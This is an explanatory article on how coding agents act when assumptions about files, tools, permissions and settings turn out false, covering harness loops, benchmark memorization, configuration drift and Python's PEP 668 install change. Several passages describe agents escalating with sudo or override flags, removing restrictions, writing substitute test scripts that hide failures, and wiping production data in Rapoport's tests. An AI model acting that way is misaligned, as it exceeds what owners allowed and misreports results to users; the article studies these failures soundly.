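# How coding agents act when their memorized assumptions about the environment turn out false

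## The gap between what a coding agent expects and what it finds

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, issuing commands and edits and reading the results. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or running a project's tests, and the agent works out the steps. Its environment is the files, tools, settings, permissions and services that its commands act on. The request leaves out much of what the agent needs to know about that environment, so the agent has to assume, for example, that the code is in a certain folder, that a certain program is installed, or that it is allowed to write to the disk. An environmental assumption is something that must be true for the agent's plan to work but that the instructions do not state. A mismatch occurs when one of these assumptions is false. The agent's next step can then range from a harmless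 second check to a change that the machine's owner would never have approved.

These mismatches have ordinary causes, such as a moved file or a laptop that lacks a program most laptops have. No attacker is involved, which separates them from prompt injection, where someone plants hostile text in a web page, meant to take control of the agent. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) likewise studies unsafe behaviour that follows a harmless error, with no adversarial input. Researchers do plant such errors in their experiments, but they do so to imitate faults that occur anyway.

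### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, gives it tools, runs its commands and sets its permissions. The model's commands change nothing on disk until the harness acts on them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides from UT Austin, splits a single step into three layers. The model, Claude Fable 5, chooses the step, Claude Code checks it against policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. In the slides, the command starts pytest, a common program for running Python tests, and the output (two tests failed, fourteen passed) becomes the model's next input.

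*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the full cycle. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which often reports finished work but may also be a question. The whole record of reasoning, actions and outputs is the trajectory of the run.

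The model therefore gets information about the machine only from this growing text, which starts out nearly empty. In Codex, one opening message sets out the rules of the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run. These rules cover which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask for permission. Another message describes the local environment, but it gives only the current folder and the type of shell (the program that interprets typed commands), not the installed programs or their versions. Users can supply more in an instruction file. Claude Code also gets the state of the project's version history and notes it saved in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*.

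A coding agent cannot look at everything on a machine before it acts. Every file it reads and every output it receives takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, and a typical machine holds far more than would fit. So the agent acts on what machines are usually like, which it has learned mostly from training. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run that saves its result to a folder named `/workspace`. The run succeeds only if that folder is writable. The task did not guarantee this, and the agent may find out only by trying.

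### What a command depends on

Suppose a user asks an agent to run the tests of a small Python project on her laptop. The agent runs `pytest -q`, which works only if several things are already in place.

The tests have to be where the agent expects them. A path is the address of a file or folder, such as `/home/ana/shop/tests`. If somebody renames one of the folders in the path, the old path no longer works.

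The tool also has to be installed, which means that the program's files are on the machine. But even if a program is installed, the shell may not find it by name. As MIT's *Course Overview + The Shell* explains, the shell looks for programs only in a list of folders called `PATH`.

`PATH` is an environment variable, a named text value that programs read from their surroundings and that affects how they run. A configuration file also holds settings, but stores them on disk, and the two can conflict. In one test case from Singh and colleagues, a configuration file contained an application's database address, but an environment variable overrode it with a setting that pointed to a missing file. The application built without an error and failed only when someone started it. An agent that had read only the configuration file would have been wrong about which database setting the application used.

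File permissions determine who may read, change or run each file. The administrator account, or superuser, can bypass most of them. On Linux and similar systems, users usually borrow its powers with the command `sudo`, which, according to Debian's *SUDO(8)* manual page, lets them run a command as the superuser if a security policy permits it. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is making a request. The access tokens of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, are typical. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* describes tokens that cover only certain actions, expire after a time, and stop working once someone revokes them. Any program that can read a file containing a token can generally use that token, including an agent whose user never meant it to have one.

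### One failed command, five next moves

On the user's laptop, the shell prints `pytest: command not found` and returns an exit status of 127, a number that indicates how the command ended. GNU's *Exit Status*, in the Bash manual, assigns 127 to a command that the shell did not find and 126 to one that it found but could not execute. The agent cannot tell from 127 alone whether pytest is installed, because the program may not exist or may exist outside the folders in `PATH`, according to Red Hat's *Exit codes demystified*.

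The agent now has some guess about the cause, and there are five things it might do.

| Next move | In the example | Cost if the guess is right | Cost if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Look for pytest in the project's own folders; read the setup notes | One or two extra commands | The same, and the output corrects the guess |
| Retry unchanged | Run `pytest -q` again | A short delay, if the fault was temporary | The same error, and lost time |
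| Substitute | Write a small script that calls the test functions directly | Little, if the agent reports the swap | A test result that looks real and is not |
| Stop and ask | Tell the user that pytest is unavailable and ask how to proceed | An interruption that the user did not need | An interruption that prevents a worse mistake |
| Escalate | Use `sudo` to install pytest for the whole machine | A lasting change that nobody requested | Damage to other software, or a breach of a deliberate restriction |

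A probe is an action that the agent takes to learn the state of the environment rather than to change it. Even introductory material draws this distinction. ESPM 157's *Coding agents*, a university course page, has students note which of an agent's tools read the world and which change it. Reading takes little effort and is usually safe, so probing does well in both columns of the table. Searching the project's folders for pytest is a probe, but searching the user's private folders for a password is not, even though it changes nothing on the disk. Jha and colleagues count access to local files outside the scope of the task among the unsafe behaviours they measure.

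Whether an agent should retry depends on the fault. Online services often cap the number of requests in a given period, and a client that has hit GitHub's cap should wait for the time stated in the response before trying again. If it keeps sending requests in the meantime, GitHub may ban it. The code "403 Forbidden" means the server understood the request and refused it. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, clients should expect the same error if they repeat the request unchanged. Retrying also fails when the program the agent calls isn't installed on the laptop.

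Substitution means making up a file, value or result, or swapping in another, to replace one that is missing. It is sometimes reasonable. If the tests are simple functions, a ten-line script can run them, and the user may not mind the change as long as she knows about it. But if the tests rely on pytest features that the script lacks, the script might fail silently, skipping half of them and finishing without an error message. The user then reads that all tests pass and releases the software. A bad substitute hides the error that a useless retry would have left on the screen.

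An agent's questions inconvenience the user more at some times than at others. One that takes her ten seconds to answer at her desk can hold up an overnight job until morning. Harnesses also differ in how often they ask for approval themselves. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve every shell command and file edit. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier (a separate automatic check) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking her. In that mode, she generally won't hear early that pytest is unavailable unless the model decides to tell her.

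Escalation is using or acquiring more access than the task or the user granted. Installing software is not in itself escalation. Installing pytest, for example, can be an ordinary repair or an escalation, depending on how the agent does it and what the user has allowed. Many Linux systems depend on their own copy of Python, so their makers can mark that copy as off limits. *Externally Managed Environments*, a specification in the Python Packaging User Guide approved in June 2022, says that an installer such as pip should check for the mark, refuse to add packages there, and point the user to a virtual environment, which is a private set of packages for one project. An agent that follows this advice gets pytest without changing anything else, and this is an ordinary repair if the user has allowed it to install packages for the project. The specification also describes an override, which should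 sound risky, and gives the flag name `--break-system-packages` as an example. With `sudo` and that flag, the agent installs pytest into the operating system's copy of Python, where a conflicting version can break other programs.

Some of these actions are also harder to reverse than others. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. The snapshots do not cover databases, deployed services or other remote systems.

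### Missing, changed or forbidden

An agent can get the same error, `pytest: command not found`, and the same exit code, 127, for at least three different reasons. Pytest may never have been installed on the machine. The developers may have recently moved it into a virtual environment, in a folder outside `PATH`. Or the company may keep test tools off the machine because its settings point to the live customer database and the tests delete records.

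The right response depends on whether the tool is missing or has moved. If it is missing, the agent should supply it by permitted means or say that it worked without it. The agent can replace a missing copy of pytest, but it can't download a data file that only the user ever had, so it has to ask for that. If the tool has moved, the agent should find it and adjust the command. A newly installed copy may appear to work but be a different version from the one the developers chose, and the test results may then differ from theirs for reasons that are hard to trace.

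A prohibition calls for a different response, because the obstacle is a person's decision. The agent can take whatever alternative that person has offered, as with the virtual environment, or it can stop and ask. Being technically able to get past the obstacle does not mean it should. In one scenario that Jha and colleagues built, the user asks for a summary of a file that the agent's account is not allowed to read, and `sudo` happens to work without a password. The machine's security policy would allow the command, but the user said nothing about using administrator rights.

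Error messages don't reliably show which kind of mismatch the agent has met. For example, GitHub returns "404 Not Found" when a client without proper authentication requests a private resource, to avoid revealing that the resource exists. It returns the same code for a mistyped address and for a type of request that the address does not support. An agent that takes the 404 at face value may conclude that a colleague deleted the project when the agent's token has expired.

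When part of an environment has been changed, the error message can suggest that something is missing or forbidden. Singh and colleagues built several such cases for their experiments. In one, a script was present and had permission to run, but an invisible extra character in its first line corrupted the name of the program that was supposed to run it, so the shell reported that a required file was not found. In another, the agents needed to start a server and used `nohup`, which keeps a program running after its terminal closes. The researchers had put a script of the same name in a folder earlier in `PATH`, and this script printed "Operation not permitted" instead of launching the server. The message suggested a problem with access rights, but the original `nohup` was still in its usual place, and the server would also start without it.

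A third case is harder to classify. The task was to repair pip, and the researchers had added one line to its configuration that stopped it from searching the public package index. Pip failed with the error "No matching distribution found", as if the package did not exist. One run of the model GPT-OSS-120B inspected the configuration, deleted the line and completed the task. Deleting the line was correct in the experiment, but on a company machine an administrator might have added it to block outside packages, and deleting it would then be escalation.

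Singh and colleagues sort assumptions into four types: what the agent expects to observe, which tools it can use, which actions are permitted or feasible, and how the environment responds. They say an agent has adapted successfully if it revises its strategy to deal with the changed condition and completes the original task. By this definition, an agent that finds `/workspace` has become read-only, restores write access and carries on has adapted. They acknowledge that completing a task can involve harmful actions or violate operational constraints, and they recommend evaluating behaviour as well as outcomes. Still, their success rates measure whether agents get past an obstacle, not whether they were entitled to. A folder may be read-only because an update went wrong or because a colleague is protecting its contents, and the definition does not separate these two situations. The permission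 setting is identical in both, so the agent cannot tell them apart by checking it again. It might learn the reason from a note in the project's files or from the person who made the change.

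## Where the expectations come from

A coding agent may look for a project's tests in a folder named `tests` that does not exist. It may have seen the project in training, or enough similar ones to make `tests` a good guess. It may have picked up the habit of looking there from the tools it trained with. The project's instruction file may list an old location, or the agent may have seen the folder earlier, before somebody moved it. The command fails the same way in every case, but the remedy depends on where the expectation came from. For example, rereading the project's instructions can correct a bad memory, but it doesn't help if the instructions are out of date.

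### Memory of particular projects

Language models train on large amounts of public code, so they can recall details of well-known projects before opening any files. Researchers have tested this mostly with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, the agent gets an issue (a user's bug report) and has to write the fix.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the text of each SWE-bench issue and the name of the repository, and asked them to name the file that needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the problems and the weakest model on 60%. On issues from seven other popular Python repositories, including NumPy and PyTorch, the best reported result was 53%. Some issues mention the faulty file, which makes the task easy, but o3 still scored 70%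 on the SWE-bench issues that contained no file path or import statement.

A model that remembers how a project is laid out could work out the right file from the class names in an issue, without remembering the bug. The results of a second test by Liang and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They showed eight models only the lines just before each faulty passage and asked for the lines that came next. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage of the developers' fix exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

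Newer models recall such details too. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models over as many as 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method of one fix in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the programmer's comment above the changed lines. Separately, while working on Django, a web framework, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a parameter called `edit_only`, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter was not in the issue, but the hidden tests required it, so the memory helped. In a project that has to stay on Django 4.0, the same memory could lead an agent to use a parameter that does not exist there.

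*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such recall is. It revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to the models piece by piece, while human experts looked for correct details that the models gave before being shown them. For every model, the experts found such details in more than 65% of the problems. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix itself or of its tests.

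Recall also depends on the project and the cue. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, tested GPT-5.4 with only a project's name and an issue number. The model identified none of the relevant files, compared with 76% when it could read the repository. An issue number contains little information, though, and the model may remember things about these projects that a more detailed cue would elicit.

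### Memory or inference

A model can get a detail right without having memorized it, because most software follows conventions. Testing models on material they cannot have seen can separate memorization from inference. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used four invented programming libraries, each with an old and a new version. Models from seven families were asked to convert code from the old version to the new. Without the conversion rules or any files to read, they met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 trials. With the rules and source files in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials. A fifth invented library had new function names in a style common in the programming languages Rust and Elm. Without seeing the rules, models from five families most often met three of its 12 requirements. They had never seen the library,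 so they must have worked by analogy.

Researchers can also take a familiar project and change its names. Mohammadi and colleagues did this with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. In 66 of 70 trials, models from all seven families passed the same 24 of 79 tests and failed the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had memorized the same library and so failed in the same place. But those 24 tests may simply be the ones that did not depend on the new names.

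Chen and colleagues changed names throughout whole repositories. Their software translated between the agent and the real code, so Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could appear as `LedgerSuite` while the program still ran as before. They also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. With all four changes in place, pass@1 (the share of tasks solved in a single attempt) fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points in four models. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the 14.4-point drop, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorization, so that figure probably overstates the usual effect. In the other three models, renaming alone lowered pass@1 by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most two points.

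Good names help even a programmer who has never seen the project, so the changes might make the problems harder regardless of memorization. To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the changes, although it needed about 8% more actions with them. This is some evidence that the changes alone did not make the problems harder to solve. But the test covered only one model, and it solved only about 19 problems, which left little room for a drop to show.

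Renaming the repositories also made agents explore more. In the two models analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code and trying things out, and the rest went into edits and tests. In one Django problem, the agent searched the original repository for a familiar function name, found the faulty code at once and finished in 37 actions. In the renamed copy, it needed 217 actions to reach the same fix.

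In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept most names but altered the contents. They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, placed near-copies beside the real file and moved constants into separate data files. The average share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. This is weaker evidence of memory, because the changes were designed to test reasoning across files and would also make the code harder for someone new to it. In the unaltered repositories, GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the problems it solved, which does fit with memory. It may have known where to look, or the issue may have made the location clear.

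Most studies of how agents behave include no such comparison. The experiments of Singh and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues, for example, can show that an agent acted on a false assumption, but they do not prove that the agent had memorized it.

### Package names and versions

Agents also have expectations about which packages exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions in April 2026 and later checked the packages they named against the public registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model named them. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, of models from 2023 and 2024, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open-weight model in the new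 test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%.

The five models had 104 invented names in common. They cannot have learned these from working packages, so they probably extended common naming patterns or repeated errors from text they had all trained on. An earlier version of Churilov's list was longer, partly because it included 26 correct names. Some Python packages have one name for installation and another for import, such as `beautifulsoup4`, which programs import as `bs4`.

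If an agent tries to install a package that does not exist, the command normally fails with a clear error. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds. Churilov found that somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and that at least 23 names suggested by the models had previously hosted malware. The models in this study answered questions without tools, so the rates describe what they expected to exist. An agent that looked packages up before installing them would install fewer bad ones.

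Library versions cause a similar problem, since libraries keep changing after a model's training data ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries made after December 2023. They described each change to 11 older and mostly small models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and asked for a code example that used it. The models used the change at least partly in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those examples ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran. Outdated memory accounts for only some of the failures to use a change. In those cases, the models used the old version 16.4% of the time and left the function out 42.1% of the time.

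The programs that agents write also rest on assumptions about the machine that will run them. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0 and a Google agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 100 programs each, with a complete list of dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs. They then ran each program on a freshly reset machine after installing only the dependencies the agent had listed.

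Of the 300 programs, 205 ran without repair. The success rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Only 10 of the 95 failures came from a package the agent had not listed. Another 50 came from bugs in the code, some of them caused by wrong assumptions about where files would be. The 95 also include 14 programs that started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

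The paper also states that programs loaded 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had listed, but its figures for this ratio are inconsistent (Python's is 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another). The extra packages are indirect dependencies, which installers normally fetch automatically.

### Habits from tools and harnesses

Models also learn ways of working, such as which command to try first or how much to look around before an edit. They may learn these in general training or in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of tasks. There is less evidence for this. Some comes from the renamed repositories, where Chen and colleagues ran every model in the same simple harness. DeepSeek-v4-Flash used 31.4% of its extra actions to run small pieces of code and see what they did. GPT-5.4-mini used 3.7% of its extra actions this way and about three quarters to search and read. Because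 the harness was the same, the difference must come from the models, but this result doesn't show which part of their training produced it.

The same model can also do better or worse depending on the harness. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 203 tasks that required upgrading a dependency and repairing the code the upgrade broke.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
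|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | not run | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | not run | 57 | 53 |

Luo and colleagues found that the harness affects how well a model performs, but their comparison can't establish whether learned habits are the reason. They compared harnesses as complete packages, which differ in their tools, their settings and the way they execute commands. The scores also don't clearly support the idea that a model expects the tools of its own developer's harness. GPT-5.5 did worse in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex, but it did just as well in GitHub's Copilot CLI as in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 solved slightly more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

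Sometimes the harness is broken. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, sorted 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that 37.6% concerned the step where the harness calls a tool. In one report, Codex displayed an edit but never applied it to the file. A user who saw only the unchanged file could easily have blamed the model.

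### Instruction files and saved notes

Many projects have a file that tells agents the project's conventions and commands, such as `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code. People write these files by hand or have an agent write them, then often forget to update them when the code changes. In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the project's working code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, across two harnesses, even where this meant writing worse code. The researchers conclude that having an outdated conventions file is worse than having no file. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result is clear.

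Following the written standard is often right, since a team may have agreed on a new convention and not yet converted the old code. But it may not be clear from the standard and the code alone which is current. The agent might find out by asking or by checking the project's version history, which records when each file last changed.

Notes that an agent saves for later sessions can go out of date in the same way. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes how Mem0, a memory system that can be added to Claude Code, makes such notes. During a session, Mem0 collects the user's prompts, the agent's replies, the paths of changed files and the errors from failed commands. It leaves out the full contents of files and most tool output. It turns what it collects into short notes, and in later sessions it retrieves the ones that best match the task. A note may therefore contain the name of the database the tests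 run on but not the configuration file that showed this, so the agent has to open the file again to check whether the note is still true.

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that old notes are dangerous because agents still retrieve them and act on them confidently. It recommends treating a saved note as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the live environment. This is a design argument, and the paper claims that such errors happen regularly but gives no measured rate.

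### Facts that changed during the session

An agent can also be wrong about something it read correctly a few minutes earlier. In *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, Rapoport (2026) tested this in August 2026 with Claude Code 2.1.247 and the models Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. He works for Backslash Security, which sells products for controlling coding agents, so his employer has an interest in alarming results. But the post describes the set-up in some detail and includes results that favour the models.

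In each run, the agent first read a configuration file, and Rapoport recorded what it saw. He then changed the file in an ordinary way, such as by editing it or switching to another branch (a parallel version of the project), without telling the agent. Next, he asked the agent to do a routine job that depended on the changed value. Claude Code ran in auto mode, with nobody present to approve actions. Rapoport scored the files that the agent had written or damaged and ignored the agent's own account of what it had done.

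| What changed after the agent read it | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the login requirement on | New production settings with login off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Someone replaced a leaked key | Old key in the deployment script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new host | Old host in the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| A branch switch changed the target database from development to production | Cleanup script run on production | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

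Rapoport also ran controls that were identical except that nothing changed between the two steps. No control run produced a wrong value, so the errors in the table came from the change, not from careless copying. In a variant where the user asked for the database wipe directly, the controls were useless because a permission rule blocked both runs before the script could start. The table gives the other variant, in which the wipe was one item in a list of chores and the control runs left production untouched.

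The rates are rough. Sonnet 5 used the old database host in 11 of 12 runs here and in 5 of 6 in another batch. The "databases" were text files with a few lines of account data, and four scenarios are too few to estimate how often such changes mislead agents in daily work. But the test establishes where the false expectation came from better than most studies of agents do, because Rapoport had a record of the agent reading the old value.

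Sonnet 5 avoided using the old key by never copying it. In eight runs it wrote a script that reads the key from its file each time the script starts, and in the other four it proposed this approach and asked before writing anything. In the database wipe runs, Opus 5 reread the configuration seven times, saw that it now pointed to production, and stopped. In the five runs where it wiped the data, it noticed afterwards and restored the file from the project's version history, which would not have contained a real production database.

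Claude Code has a safeguard against one form of this error. If a file has changed since the agent read it, the harness blocks the agent from overwriting it until the agent rereads it. The safeguard did not help with the login setting or the key, because the agent read each value in one file and wrote it into another.

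## How software environments drift from what is expected

Rapoport changed his test files on purpose, but on working machines, colleagues, software updates and automatic tools make similar changes every day, and often nobody updates the record. The system's real settings gradually diverge from the recorded or intended ones, which engineers call configuration drift. An agent can then read the record correctly and still be wrong about the machine. Much of the research on drift is about human administrators, who had this problem long before coding agents existed.

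### Configuration errors in systems run by people

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 configuration errors that users had reported. Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers, and 237 came from four open-source systems: CentOS (a version of Linux), the MySQL database, the Apache web server and OpenLDAP, which stores directories of users and accounts.

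Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% of the errors were mistakes in a parameter, a single setting such as a size limit or a file path. The rest involved incompatible software or the way its components fitted together. Between 38.1% and 53.7% of the parameter mistakes broke a rule that a program could have checked. For example, the storage system accepted one network name only in lower case. In the other mistakes, the value was legal but did not do what the user wanted, so a format check could not catch them.

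Some configuration rules span several systems. In one case, the settings for PHP, a language for web programs, allowed 400 persistent connections to a MySQL database that accepted only 300, though each file looked fine by itself. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of the configuration errors involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on another machine. An agent could read every configuration file in a project and still miss such an error.

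Yin and colleagues also recorded how the software reacted to each error.

| System | Errors | Message identified the error | Reaction left the cause unclear | Quiet failure | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage | 309 | 15.5% | 49.5% | 23.9% | 11.0% |
| CentOS | 60 | 11.7% | 54.9% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| MySQL | 55 | 7.2% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Apache | 60 | 13.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
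| OpenLDAP | 62 | 14.5% | 45.2% | 22.6% | 17.7% |

Across all five systems, a message identified the error in about 14% of cases, and about a quarter of the errors caused a silent failure. Even when a value broke a checkable rule, no system identified the error more than 26.9% of the time. People diagnosed problems much faster with an explicit message, while misleading messages did harm.

The sample contains only problems that somebody reported. A user who gets a clear message can often fix the setting without contacting anyone, so the table probably understates how often messages help. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The software is now at least 15 years old, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

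Many of these errors had nothing to do with drift. In the commercial system, 53.4% came up when customers first used a feature or installation, and 32.4% in something that had worked before. For CentOS, the figures were 66.6% and 16.7%. An agent that finds a broken setting therefore can't assume that an earlier version of it worked.

In their conference talk, Yin and colleagues attributed 31% of customer-reported issues to configuration and only 15% to bugs. In their survey *Systems Approaches to Tackling Configuration Errors* (2015), Xu and Zhou call configuration errors one of the dominant causes of system failures. Singh and colleagues cite both works as part of their reason for testing agents on four kinds of broken assumption. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) examined 823 cases, asked whether older classifications of causes still suited modern software,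 and proposed a new one.

### Manual changes and lost records

Many companies define their servers, networks and databases in code, which they can review and use to rebuild everything. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and Terraform is the most popular tool for it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan et al., 2025) distinguishes three versions of the same infrastructure. The first is the code, which describes what the engineers want. The second is a state file, which records what Terraform has created. The third is the infrastructure itself, which the cloud provider reports on part by part, with no single list. The command `terraform plan` shows which changes would bring the infrastructure in line with the code, and `terraform apply` makes them.

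Engineers often have good reasons to bypass infrastructure code. In interviews with a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues found that engineers use whatever tool is fastest during an outage. When tuning performance, they try many values, and clicking a button is faster than editing and deploying code each time. When hunting for a bug, they turn on extra logging. Drift begins if nobody copies these changes back into the code. The interviews give no estimate of how often this happens.

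Suppose an engineer doubles a server's memory by hand during an outage. The server is in Terraform's state file, so the next `terraform plan` shows the difference, and the next `terraform apply` restores the old size unless somebody steps in, which may bring the outage back. If she had added a second server instead, Terraform would have no record of it and would neither report nor change it. In both cases, an agent that relied on the Terraform code to describe the company's servers would be wrong.

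If someone loses Terraform's state file, the infrastructure keeps running, but Terraform has no record of having created it and plans to create it all again. The same thing happens if someone runs Terraform on a new laptop without the state file. The plan looks like one for a first installation, so a person or an agent reading it could easily conclude that nothing exists yet.

Drift can also begin without anyone changing a setting. *RIVA* (2026), which uses language-model agents to detect drift, lists automatic scaling as one cause, because it changes the infrastructure without changing the code that defines it. It also lists faults in which the provider creates a resource with missing or wrong properties and reports no error, so the resource differs from its description in the code from the start.

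### Upgrades, new defaults and overrides

An upgrade can change what a machine does even if the owner leaves every setting alone. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for bookworm* lists dozens of such changes in Debian 12, a Linux release code-named bookworm. By default, Debian 12 no longer installs rsyslog, a program that writes system messages to text files such as `/var/log/syslog`. The messages go into a binary journal instead, which users read with `journalctl`. An agent that looks for the old text file and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that the system logged no errors.

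Machines upgraded from an older Debian release can keep rsyslog, so two computers with the same version of Debian may store their log messages in different places. Checking the version number is sensible, but it wouldn't show where a particular machine stores them.

The same release replaced youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, with a similar one, yt-dlp. Debian kept an empty package under the old name that installs yt-dlp. The list of installed packages can therefore include youtube-dl on a machine where the command `youtube-dl` does not exist. Trying the command is a better test here than reading the list.

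Overrides can cause mismatches even when no software has been upgraded. In Singh and colleagues' example, an environment variable took precedence over the database address in a configuration file. Such a variable may exist in one terminal window but not in another, so the user and the agent can run the same command in the same folder and connect to different databases.

### Python's changed install command

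For years, people added a Python package to a Linux machine by typing `pip install` and the package's name, sometimes with `sudo` in front. On many systems, that command now fails, because the system's makers have marked their copy of Python as off limits to pip. The mark goes back to a proposal by Thomas, Klose and colleagues (2021), in *PEP 668*. (A PEP is a Python Enhancement Proposal, a design document for changes to the language and its tools.)

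The mark is meant to keep users' packages from breaking the system's own tools. Thomas and colleagues give the example of `dnf`, the program that installs software on Fedora, another version of Linux. A single `pip install` can break `dnf`, and recovery is hard because people would use `dnf` to repair the system. Undoing the change with `sudo pip uninstall` could further damage the system by removing packages that came with it. Installing a package only for one's own account, with `--user`, carried some of the same risk because the system's Python also searches the packages installed for that account.

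The mark is a small file named `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` in Python's standard library folder. The file is there only if the operating system's makers add it, so a copy of Python compiled from the original source code still accepts the old command.

The proposal also forbids pip from changing or deleting files outside the folders it installs into, even when a user overrides the mark. This makes an override less destructive than the old command, but a new package can still take precedence over the system's copy and break whatever depends on it.

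Debian adopted the mark in version 12. In February 2023, Rivera (2023) announced it in the notes to Debian's pip package. In the online discussion of *PEP 668*, a Debian developer reported hearing from worried users even before the release. Their concern was justified. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has a tool named Blubber that generates build instructions, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Blubber*, the pip commands it produced no longer worked on Debian 12. The change also reached the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with beginners, as piwheels' *Debian Bookworm and Raspberry Pi 5* (2023) reported. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, adopted it too, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 668?*

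Old tutorials and build scripts still contain the plain command, so a model trained on them can reasonably assume it will work, and on some machines it does.

Debian's *pip install changes should be documented* (2023), a bug report, reproduces the full error message, which begins with "error: externally-managed-environment" and then offers alternatives. The message suggests Debian's own installer, `apt`, for packages that Debian supplies, and gives the commands for creating a virtual environment for other packages. For complete applications, it recommends pipx, which creates a separate virtual environment for each program. A note at the end mentions the override, `--break-system-packages`, "at the risk of breaking your Python installation or OS". According to the Python Packaging User Guide, the operating system's makers write the advice between the opening line and the closing note, so it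 differs from one system to another.

Installing a package with pipx or in a virtual environment respects the owner's choice. So does installing it with `apt`, since the marker file is there to leave system packages to `apt`. But `apt` needs administrator rights and changes the machine for everyone, so an agent should get the user's permission first. Adding the override flag takes the fewest keystrokes, but it goes against the owner's choice unless the owner has asked for it. Deleting the marker file is worse, because it also removes the protection for everyone who later uses pip on that machine.

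A container is a packaged environment, usually for a single application, that people can discard and rebuild. Thomas and colleagues consider the risk lower in containers and allow container images to omit the mark, partly so that existing build scripts keep working. The current guide still permits this in some cases but recommends that official images keep the mark. An agent may therefore see the same command succeed in one Debian container and fail in another. In a disposable container that the user has handed over for the job, the override may do no harm.

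### Loud and silent failures

The pip error is a loud failure. The command stops and prints the reason, and nothing on the machine changes. Debian 12 also introduced a change that can cause a silent failure, in which a command does not do what the user intended but gives no error message.

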